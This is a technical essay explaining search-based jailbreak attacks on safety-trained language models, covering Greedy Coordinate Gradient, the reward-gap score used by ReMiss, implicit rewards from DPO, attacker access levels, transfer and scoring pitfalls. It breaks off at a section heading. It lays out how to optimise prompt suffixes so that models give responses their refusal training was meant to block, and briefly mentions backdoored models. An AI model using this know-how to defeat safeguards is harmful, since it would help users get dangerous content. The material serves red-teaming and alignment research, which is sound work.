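# Search-based jailbreaks and the implicit reward for refusing

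## Refusals, jailbreaks and the parts of a search attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give a response its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, trying role-plays, cover stories and odd phrasings until one works. Search attacks automate this process by generating many candidate prompts, scoring each one, and building new candidates from those that score best. The results depend heavily on the scoring method, because it determines which prompts the search builds on. The best-known early attack scored a prompt by how likely it made one particular agreeing answer. A later proposal bases the score on the effect of safety training. It compares the chat model with the model its developers started from and treats the difference as an implicit reward for refusing.

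### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

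The same computation gives a probability for a whole response. Write π for the model, x for the prompt and y for a response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. Then

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the four tokens of a short response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.09. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, even though each token is likely. Longer products soon become too small to handle comfortably, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For the four-token response, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 1.39 = −2.41. A total closer to zero means a more likely response.

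Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can feed in a prompt along with any response y and read off the probability the model gives each token of y, without waiting for the model to write it. They can then measure how likely the model is to give an answer it would almost never produce, and check whether a change in the prompt makes that answer more likely.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

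A model pretrained on a huge body of text learns to continue a harmful request much as it would continue anything else, because that text includes plenty of harmful material. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with polite refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and adjust the model to raise the summed log-probabilities of the desired answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a mix with only about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

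Developers also train on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce responses with high predicted reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined this with supervised fine-tuning, according to *RISA* (2026). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of responses. In safety training, each pair consists of a preferred refusal and a response with the prohibited content, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) describe in *Addition by Subtraction*. For each response, DPO subtracts the log-probability under a frozen reference model from the log-probability under the model being trained, and it trains the model to make this difference larger for the refusal than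 for the prohibited response.

Each of these methods shifts probability from some responses to others on the training prompts, rather than installing a rule. Developers rely on this shift carrying over to new prompts, but it does so unevenly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless refusals to models learning to react to phrases that happened to appear in harmful training requests, including innocent phrases. The models then refuse ordinary users who write those phrases. The paper is concerned with these users, but if refusals depend partly on wording, attackers also have a reason to change theirs.

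In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse, using supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and that developers could correct with small edits. No method achieved all three. Newer models refuse plainly worded harmful requests more reliably than older ones. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who classified 116 published attacks and ran nine of them on recent models, found that reliably refusing plain requests did not imply robustness to jailbreaks.

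### A score and a way of searching

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's formal definition of a jailbreak starts with a harmful request x that the target model π refuses. The attacker changes x into a modified prompt x′ that gets the model to give a response it should refuse to give. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, add that x′ must keep the meaning of x, so the attacker can't succeed by asking for something else. They concentrate on attacks that append a suffix s to the unchanged request, so that x′ is x followed by s.

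Let x be the request "Explain how to do [harmful task]." The refusal, y+, is "I can't help with that." The harmful completion, y−, begins "Here is how to do [harmful task]" and may go on to give the instructions. The plus sign marks the response the developers prefer, and the minus sign marks the one they don't. An attacker wants a prompt x′ that gets the model to produce something like y−.

An attacker can't try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size Llama 2 uses, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of twenty tokens. The attacker therefore needs a way to score candidate prompts and a way to find candidates that score well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks as a loop with four steps: propose candidates, score them, select some, and update whatever produces the next batch. Scoring is one step, and the other three make up the search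 procedure. An attacker can often change the scoring method and keep the search procedure, or the reverse. The same genetic algorithm can look for prompts that make y− more probable or prompts that another language model rates highly, and the same score can be used in a random search or in a beam search, which extends several partial suffixes in parallel.

Scoring prompts only by whether they work gives a search no guidance when every candidate scores zero, and nearly all candidates fail. Nasr and colleagues say that a yes-or-no score turns their own attack into little more than random search. A graded score gives the search more guidance, but a prompt can earn a good score without being a jailbreak. In one of their experiments, against a defence called StruQ, the attacking model could choose both the phrase it had to elicit and the prompt around it. Because language models tend to echo repeated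 text, it learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score without weakening the defence.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker's access to the target model determines which scores the attacker can compute. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the model's weights and can inspect its internal states and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change any quantity in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access, as does a developer testing its own product.

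With probability access, the attacker sends prompts and gets token probabilities back, but no gradients. These probabilities are enough to compute the log-probability of y+ or y− after any candidate prompt. An attacker who can also run a suitable reference model can compute the implicit reward. Without gradients, however, the attacker has no guide to which change to try next and must test each new word in the prompt to learn its effect.

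An attacker with text-only access sees only the response. A person or program must then judge the text, and small improvements are very hard to detect. Suppose a new suffix raises the chance of a harmful completion from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. Token probabilities would show this tenfold gain at once, but an attacker who samples twenty responses before the change and twenty after will almost certainly see forty refusals.

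These levels are usually called white-box, gray-box and black-box, but papers use the terms inconsistently. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko allow a black-box attacker to see log-probabilities, while Mia and colleagues do not. Xie and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attack that reads response probabilities from the target and has full access only to the reference model. Comparing attacks across papers therefore requires checking what information each attacker received.

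An attacker with limited access to a closed model can search on an open model instead, then try the resulting prompt on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when the prompt works there too.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most attacks in this literature are compared with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG needs full access to the model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the representative token-level attack.

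GCG's score is the target likelihood, the probability of one fixed response. The search minimises

L(s) = −log π(y− | x followed by s),

where y− is only a short opening that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues' intuition was that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on. They had reasons for the length, too. A complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording when many would serve, and to one request. A single agreeing word would be too loose, since a suffix could earn it by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless.

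The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, twenty tokens long in the original experiments, and improves it one token at a time. At each step GCG

1. computes the gradient of L at every position of the suffix, which yields an estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how L would change if that token stood there;
2. keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position;
3. draws 512 single-token swaps at random from this pool and runs the model to find the exact value of L for each;
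4. makes the swap with the lowest L.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps, which comes to 256,000 exact evaluations for one suffix.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, because a token can't be changed slightly in the way that an attacker on an image classifier can make a pixel slightly darker. *ADAPT* (2026) explains how GCG can still compute a gradient. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. This gives the same result as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in the right place and zeros elsewhere, and multiplication, unlike a lookup, has a gradient. If E(a) is the embedding of the current token and E(v) that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in L is the dot product of E(v) − E(a) with the gradient at E(a). The estimate is reliable for tiny moves, but a swap goes the whole distance from one embedding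 to another, and L may change quite differently over that distance. Step 3 therefore checks the shortlisted swaps exactly.

Using the gradient to shortlist candidates may help GCG less than the method's name suggests. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared two searches on a model hardened with a defence called SecAlign. The searches were identical except that only one used the gradient to pick candidates, and on average their losses fell along nearly the same curve. This was only one defended model, and the gradient may help more elsewhere. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a flaw in the ranking itself, which can rank a token highly because its embedding is far away rather than because it lies in the right direction. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) kept the rest of GCG unchanged but replaced the true gradient with a rough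 prediction from the model's internal state. On a standard set of harmful requests called HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 51% of requests with the predicted gradient and 49% with the true one against Qwen2.5-3B, and on 19% and 17% against Llama-2-7B. Random suffixes with no search succeeded on 6% and 8%. A rough prediction was good enough for picking candidates when the final choice was based on an exact score, which is encouraging for attackers who have no gradients.

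Percentages like these are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge counts as harmful. In the original experiments, GCG reached 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a separate suffix for each request. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests reached 84% on the Llama model, tested on 100 requests not used in the search. Suffixes found on open models also transferred to commercial models of the time. Zou and colleagues reported 87% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4 and 2% for Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

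An ASR depends on the attack's budget, target, requests and judge as well as the attack itself, so these figures don't give a single success rate for GCG. Zou and colleagues got 56% on a Llama 2 model. Ciosek and colleagues got 17% on a Llama 2 model of the same size, but they stopped after 25 steps, used a shorter suffix and drew on different requests.

### Why developers attack their own models

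Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Developers now have their own reasons to run such searches. One is to find prompts that they can train the model to refuse. This training requires many prompts, which is partly why Ciosek and colleagues wanted a faster GCG.

The other reason is measurement. A developer who tests a model on a fixed list of old jailbreaks learns only whether it resists those jailbreaks, which its training may well have covered. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how misleading such tests can be by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. When the team adapted its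 attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. The team set no tight limit on computing because, in its view, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary processors.

Gradients played only a small part in that result. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against a single defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack trained by reinforcement learning. They still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. In a competition with more than 500 entrants, human attackers beat every prompt-injection challenge the team set.

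## The implicit reward and the gap between refusing and complying

The implicit reward accounts for whether safety training made the agreeing answer less probable, which GCG's score, the target likelihood, does not. It comes from an equation in RLHF that determines what the trained model should be, given a starting model and a reward. The equation can also be solved for the reward, so anyone who has the starting model and the trained model can calculate a reward that would turn the first into the second.

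### Reward maximisation with a penalty

Let r(x, y) be the reward that RLHF assigns to a response y to a prompt x. Training can't simply make this reward as high as possible. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising the reward alone collapses the model, because the best it can then do is put all its probability on top-scoring responses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref. For one prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

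(average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, also justify the penalty on the grounds that a learned reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

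This problem has an exact solution. Define

Z(x) = the sum over all responses y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The model π\* takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that they again sum to one. A little algebra turns the quantity that training maximises into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

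The first term doesn't depend on π, so training can't change it. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the solution is π\*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a harmful request. The reference model refuses 10% of the time and complies 90% of the time. Refusing has a reward of 2, complying has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1 gives 0.74 and 0.90. Their sum, Z, is 1.64, so the trained model refuses 45% of the time. With β at 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller, and the trained model refuses 86% of the time.

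### From the models back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example with β at 1, the probability of refusing rose from 0.10 to 0.45. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.51, and adding log Z, which is 0.49, gives the original reward of 2.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this equation, whose first term is the implicit reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that every language model defines an implicit reward through the probabilities it gives to responses. The paper compares this design with an explicit reward model, which has an extra layer that turns a language model's internal state into a score.

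Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, apply the equation to any fine-tuned model, including those whose developers never used a reward. This works because any model π is the exact optimum for the reward r = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. With this reward, exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref, so each term in the sum for Z(x) becomes π(y | x) and the sum is one. The formula for π\* then gives back π itself. Xie and colleagues can therefore calculate an implicit reward for the Vicuna models, which learned by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared.

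This generality also limits what the implicit reward can show. A model fine-tuned to give more harmful answers would also be optimal for its own implicit reward, so the calculation can't reveal what the developers were aiming for or whether training had a single aim. It measures how fine-tuning changed the probabilities, including side effects such as a new tone or more frequent bullet points. Calling these changes a reward is an interpretation, and evidence is needed to establish whether it helps explain jailbreaks.

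Outsiders usually don't know β, and a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning has no β. Mitchell and colleagues set β to 1, and the rest of this section does the same. Any other positive value would multiply every implicit reward by the same number, without changing which of two responses has the higher reward.

### Why the score needs two responses

Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give, which nobody can compute for a real model. DPO avoids the problem because its training data consist of comparisons. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

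P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Both rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt leaves every preference unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this also leaves the optimal model unchanged. So neither the raters' choices nor the finished model determines the absolute level of reward at a given prompt. The log ratio gives one possible level, where Z(x) equals one. This choice does no harm during DPO training, because the two responses in each comparison share a prompt.

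A jailbreak search, however, compares prompts, and the implicit reward has a different arbitrary level for each prompt. This is a problem if an attacker scores each modified prompt x′ by the implicit reward of the harmful completion y− alone. For example, suppose the attacker adds a suffix of unrelated words. A reference model that merely continues text might produce more unrelated words, making both the refusal y+ and the harmful completion y− 55 times less likely than before. If the chat model ignored the suffix and answered as usual, both implicit rewards would rise by log 55, or about 4, so the attacker's score would improve without any change in the chat model's behavior.

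Subtracting one implicit reward from the other removes this false improvement, since both rose by the same amount. Xie and colleagues say they use the difference for this reason, and they note that the distortion matters most when the prompt itself is being optimised. The subtraction only removes effects that the two responses share, so a suffix that makes y− more likely without affecting y+ still changes the difference, as an attacker would want.

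### The reward gap

The reward gap of a modified prompt x′ is the implicit reward of the refusal minus that of the harmful completion:

gap(x′) = log[π(y+ | x′) / π_ref(y+ | x′)] − log[π(y− | x′) / π_ref(y− | x′)].

Xie and colleagues call this quantity ReGap. They treat a value near or below zero as a sign that the reward is misspecified at that prompt, and their attack, ReMiss, searches for suffixes that lower it.

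The four probabilities can also be grouped by model instead of by response:

gap(x′) = log[π(y+ | x′) / π(y− | x′)] − log[π_ref(y+ | x′) / π_ref(y− | x′)].

The first term is the target's log-odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the refusal is than the harmful completion. The second is the reference model's log-odds for the same two responses. Log-odds of zero mean the responses are equally likely, +3 means the refusal is about 20 times more likely, and −3 means the harmful completion is about 20 times more likely. The gap is the first term minus the second, so it measures how far training has moved the odds towards refusal at that prompt.

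It doesn't measure where the odds ended up. Four invented cases show the difference:

| Target's log-odds of refusing | Reference model's log-odds | Reward gap | Likelier response from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −4 | 10 | Refusal, by about 403 to 1 |
| −1 | −5 | 4 | Harmful completion, by about 2.7 to 1 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | Harmful completion, by about 20 to 1 |
| +3 | +5 | −2 | Refusal, by about 20 to 1 |

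With a gap of 10, the reference model favoured the harmful completion by about 55 to 1, and training turned this into a firm preference for refusing. With a gap of 4, training also raised the odds of refusing, but the reference model had favoured the harmful completion so strongly that it is still likelier. A gap of zero means that training left the odds at this prompt unchanged, so the harmful completion is likelier in that row only because the reference model already favoured it. With a gap of −2, training lowered the odds of refusing, but the target still prefers refusing by 20 to 1. This can happen because pretrained models refuse some harmful requests without any safety training.

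An extreme case is a model compared with itself. Its gap is zero at every prompt, however firmly or rarely it refuses.

The identity also shows that a search can reduce the gap in two ways. If the log-odds of refusing start at +6 for the target and −4 for the reference model, the search can lower the target's log-odds to −4, which probably produces a jailbreak. Or it can find a suffix that raises the reference model's log-odds to +6 and leaves the target's unchanged. The gap is zero in both cases, but in the second the odds that the target refuses are still 403 to 1.

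### How often the gap and the odds disagree

Disagreement between the two measures is common in ordinary preference training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out what perfect training on a comparison would produce. If a share a of raters prefers y+, then

target's log-odds = reference model's log-odds + (1/β) × log[a / (1 − a)].

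Training adds a fixed amount, the gap, to the reference model's log-odds of the refusal over the harmful completion. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the refusal and β is 0.5, so training adds 4.4. If the reference model's log-odds were −5, the target model's would be −0.6, and the harmful completion would still be almost twice as likely as the refusal, even if training fit these ratings perfectly. With β at 0.1, training would add 22, and the refusal would be far more likely.

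Actual training falls well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three models on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For some pairs, the reference model had given the worse response a higher probability than the better one. In the run they describe in most detail, on Pythia 2.8B, training had corrected the order in fewer than 10% of these pairs by the time the model did best on held-out data, although the reward gap had widened steadily. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report a similar mismatch in *SimPO*. After DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training examples.

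Many of these pairs consisted of two plausible answers to an everyday question, and most did not compare a refusal with harmful instructions. Training to refuse may shift the odds much more. The results show that a positive gap often coexists with the wrong ranking, but they don't measure how often this happens for harmful requests.

The opposite mismatch, a negative gap in a model that behaves well, appears in Xie and colleagues' data. They measured the gap on five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a phrase that triggers harmful answers. For y+, they used a response sampled from the same model for the same prompt without the phrase. When the phrase was absent, the gap was still below zero for about 20% of prompts, so a threshold of zero would have flagged these even though the model had given harmless responses.

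The gap can be positive even when training made the refusal less probable. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. Suppose training lowers the probability of the refusal y+ from 0.001 to 0.0005 and that of the compliant response y− from 0.01 to 0.0001. The log-odds rise from −2.3 to +1.6, a gap of 3.9, but the model now gives this refusal half as often as before. The gap doesn't measure changes in the other responses, which hold nearly all of the model's probability.

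### One string for each kind of response

The formula contains exactly one refusal and one harmful completion, but a model can refuse in thousands of ways and comply in many more. Attackers and developers both want to know the total probability of all refusals and the total probability of all harmful answers. Nobody can list all these responses, so y+ and y− have to stand for them.

The probability of a single refusal, y+, can be a poor measure of how often the model refuses. Suppose y+ is "I can't help with that", and the target gives it a probability of 0.30 and all other refusals a combined 0.65. A suffix that asks for formal language makes the target more likely to write refusals such as "I am unable to assist with this request". The probability of y+ drops to 0.003, other refusals rise to 0.947, and the total stays at 0.95. If the suffix doesn't change the reference model's probabilities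 and y− keeps its probability under the target, the gap falls by log 100, or about 4.6. A gap of 4 would become negative even though the model refuses just as often. If the suffix also lowered the reference model's probability of y+ by the same factor, the two changes would cancel, so comparing the target with a reference model offers some protection.

The reverse error is to miss a successful jailbreak. A suffix may lead the target to give the harmful instructions under a title or in another language, without the opening words of y−. The probability of y− may then hardly rise, leaving the gap positive.

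The gap is the difference between the implicit rewards of y+ and y−, so replacing y+ with another refusal changes the gap by exactly the difference between the two refusals' implicit rewards. If training raised the probability of one stock phrase much more than that of its paraphrases, the gap for a given prompt will be large with that phrase but may be close to zero with a paraphrase. Xie and colleagues choose y+ by sampling the target model's response to the unmodified request, and take y− from a standard dataset that pairs harmful requests with agreeing responses. Their y+ is therefore typical of how the model refuses the unmodified request, but not necessarily of how it would refuse the modified one.

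Length causes a further problem, because long strings have such low total probabilities. A refusal of five tokens at 0.5 each is about 1,200 times likelier than a harmful answer of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each. The log-odds of refusing are about +7, largely because of the difference in length. Meng and colleagues avoid this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens and dropping the reference model. The reward gap deals with length in a different way. The implicit reward is a sum of token-by-token differences between the two models:

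log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = the sum, over the tokens of y, of (log-probability under π − log-probability under π_ref).

A token to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to the implicit reward, so extra length matters only where their probabilities differ. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their unaligned base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found the differences concentrated in the first few tokens. Most of the implicit reward of y− probably comes from its first few tokens too.

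### Which reference model

Chat models have usually gone through several stages of training, so "the model it was trained from" can mean more than one thing. Rafailov and colleagues use the model after supervised fine-tuning, just before training on preferences, while Mitchell and colleagues use the pretrained model. The gap adds up across stages, so its size depends on this choice. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are −4 after pretraining, +5 after supervised fine-tuning and +6 in the finished model. The gap is 10 when measured from the pretrained model, but only 1 when measured from the model after supervised fine-tuning, which had already learned to refuse. Someone who saw only the gap of 1 might think the refusal was fragile, although the finished model's odds of refusing are 403 to 1 whichever starting point is used. For questions about safety training as a whole, the pretrained model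 is the more natural choice, since developers often teach refusal at more than one stage.

Many developers release a chat model without its earlier versions, or release neither. When Rafailov and colleagues lacked the right starting model, they made one by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses in their data. Attackers rarely have the developer's data, so they use a different pretrained model as a stand-in. This adds an error:

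measured gap = true gap + (true reference model's log-odds − stand-in's log-odds).

If the true reference model's log-odds are −4 and the stand-in's are −1, a true gap of 10 appears as 7. The error comes from differences between the two pretrained models, not from the target's safety training. Perhaps one of them saw more polite refusals in its training text. An error that was the same for every suffix would do little harm to a search, since it wouldn't change the ranking of candidates, but a gap of zero would no longer mean that training had given refusal no advantage. An error that varies from suffix to suffix also affects the ranking, so the search may favour prompts on which the two pretrained models disagree.

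Xie and colleagues used the pretrained Llama2-7b as the reference model for every target. Llama2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b were trained from it, but Vicuna-13b was trained from a larger model in the same family, and Mistral-7b-instruct from a different company's model. ReMiss still succeeded most often against Mistral, which is good evidence that the search can work with the wrong reference model. But Mistral was also an easy target for the other attacks, so the result is poor evidence that the score was measuring the effect of Mistral's safety training.

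They also varied the reference model when attacking Llama2-7b-chat. With the true reference model, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 10.6% of test requests. With TinyLlama-1.1b, a much smaller model from other developers, the figure was again 10.6%, but the success rate for a single attempt fell from 4.8% to zero. Without a reference model, the search only raised the probability of y− and lowered that of y+, and no attempt succeeded.

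Xie and colleagues explain the last result by saying that the reference model keeps the search from overdoing its attack on y+. This is plausible, because the easiest way to make a particular refusal unlikely is to disrupt the context, for instance by adding text that makes any sensible reply improbable. If that makes y+ a thousand times less likely under both models and doesn't change the probability of y−, the log-odds of y+ over y− fall by 6.9 in both models. The gap between the models stays the same, so the added text doesn't help the search.

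In the search, however, Xie and colleagues multiply the target's log-odds by 50 or, for Llama2-7b-chat, by 75, and leave the reference model's log-odds unmultiplied. The weighted score is therefore much closer to the target's own odds than to the reward gap. With a weight of 75, the wrecked context would lower the score by 75 × 6.9, and the reference model would offset only 6.9 of that. The zero point also moves, because a score of zero now means that the target's log-odds are one seventy-fifth of the reference model's. In practice, the two responses are then about equally likely under the target.

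*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this weighting an explicit parameter, α. It trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and scores a prompt by the defender's log-odds of the harmful response minus α times the reference model's. With α at 1, the score is the reward gap with its sign reversed, and with α at 0, it depends only on the defender. Apart from sign and scale, Xie and colleagues' weight of 75 corresponds to an α of about 0.013. The defender starts as a copy of the reference model, so with α at 1 every prompt would score zero in the first round, and the attacker would have nothing to learn from.

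It is therefore odd that removing a term with so little weight reduced ReMiss's success rate from 10.6% to zero. The test set had 104 requests, so successes fell from 11 to none, and each figure comes from a single training run. Repeated runs with several values of the weight would show how much the reference model contributes.

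## Which score the search should follow

The reward gap competes with two simpler scores that need no reference model, and with a fourth that replaces the fixed responses with a judge's ratings. Written so that a higher value is better for the attacker, they are:

- target likelihood: log π(y− | x′)
- log-odds of complying: log π(y− | x′) − log π(y+ | x′)
- reward gap with its sign reversed: log π(y− | x′) − log π(y+ | x′) − [log π_ref(y− | x′) − log π_ref(y+ | x′)]
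- expected harmfulness: the sum over all responses y of π(y | x′) × h(y), where h(y) is a judge's rating of y from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful)

The log-odds use the likelihood of the refusal as well as that of the target, and the reward gap also uses the reference model. A fair test of either addition would keep everything else the same.

### When the model agrees and then refuses

Target likelihood rises whenever the agreeing opening y− becomes more probable, whatever the model writes next. But the chance of a harmful response has two parts:

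P(harmful) = P(y−) × P(harmful after y−) + P(another opening) × P(harmful after another opening).

Target likelihood measures only P(y−). Suppose only responses that open with y− can be harmful. One suffix makes the model open with y− 60% of the time, but only 5% of those responses are harmful, so the attack succeeds 3% of the time. A second suffix produces y− only 10% of the time, but 80% of those responses are harmful, so it succeeds 8% of the time. A search that follows target likelihood would keep the first suffix.

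Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that GCG found a suffix that gave the agreeing opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the response harmlessly. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* that models often repeat a stock agreeing phrase and then immediately refuse. They attribute this to the phrase, which is improbable to begin with and has little to do with the request. On Vicuna-13b, Xie and colleagues found that a high target loss (the negative log-likelihood of the target response) usually meant failure, but a low one didn't guarantee success. Many prompts failed even with a loss below 0.3, which by their definition is a target probability of at least 74%.

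The second part of the sum matters too, because a model can give harmful content after a different opening. Geisler and colleagues saw models refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway. In one attack on Llama 3 using their own score, the agreeing opening became more likely at first, but less likely again after the model's most likely response turned harmful at step 17. Those later steps would have scored worse on target likelihood.

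One remedy is to keep the score and choose a better y−. AdvPrefix, a method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, selects openings that the target model is fairly likely to write and that usually lead to harmful content when its response is made to begin with them. Xiu and colleagues replace y− during the search. In each round they sample responses from the target model, rate them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal, and make the best one the new y−. They report 100% success on 40 open models. However, they counted successes with a scorer that combines much the same qualities, so the search was optimising for nearly the same measure that was used to evaluate it. The rival attacks they tested did not have this advantage, and the strongest averaged 53.2% on four models.

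### What one refusal can reveal

Adding y+ to the score penalises prompts after which the model is still likely to refuse. This should help only indirectly with the agree-then-refuse problem, since y+ is a refusal from the first word. The search also becomes dependent on how well this one refusal represents other refusals.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected useful data on this in *Safety Offset Learning*, a study of fine-tuning rather than jailbreaks. They reworded harmless instructions to make a safety-trained model more likely to refuse them, then trained the model to answer, which also weakened its refusals of harmful requests. Their beam search scored each rewording partly by the probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." This was in effect a jailbreak search with the goal reversed, since the attacker was trying to produce refusals.

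For each of 100 instructions, they selected four rewordings at increasing probabilities of that sentence. They then counted how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused, using a list of refusal phrases:

| Average loss per token on the fixed refusal | Equivalent probability per token | Rewordings refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.89 | 41% | 18% |
| 0.58 | 56% | 49% |
| 0.26 | 77% | 88% |

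The probability of one string tracked the refusal rate well across these groups. This is stronger evidence than the same match on ordinary prompts would be, because the search optimized that probability directly and might have raised it without producing more refusals.

The change in the fixed sentence's probability was much less informative about individual prompts. Wang and colleagues also examined 658 rewordings that drew no detected refusal. After 99.7% of them, the fixed sentence was more likely than it had been after the original instruction. The search had moved these prompts towards refusal, but the change in probability alone couldn't show that the model would still answer them.

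A jailbreak search relies on the opposite inference, that a less likely refusal string means fewer refusals. This inference is weaker because a model can refuse in other words. If it gives one particular refusal 0.1% of the time, its total refusal rate could be anything from 0.1% to 100%. The probability of y+ is therefore only a lower bound on the refusal rate, while an attacker wants an upper bound. The fine-tuning study doesn't show how much this matters in practice, because it raised the string's probability on harmless instructions and never lowered it on harmful ones. It also had no reference model, so it tested only one component of the reward gap.

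Shortening the string reduces the computation needed for scoring but doesn't remove the difficulty. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first token of the response as a stand-in for refusal. This was misleading in about 10% of samples, rarely for most kinds of jailbreak but very often for a few. That average error is more worrying in a search than in a measurement, where it might be tolerable, because a search can drift towards the kinds of prompt for which the score is wrong.

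### How well the reward gap separates successes from failures

The most direct evidence for the reward gap comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested how well the gap and target likelihood each separated prompts that worked from those that didn't. They used prompts that two searches, ReMiss and AdvPrompter, had produced against Vicuna-13b for AdvBench, a test set of harmful requests. ReMiss follows the reward gap, while AdvPrompter is a similar method that follows target likelihood.

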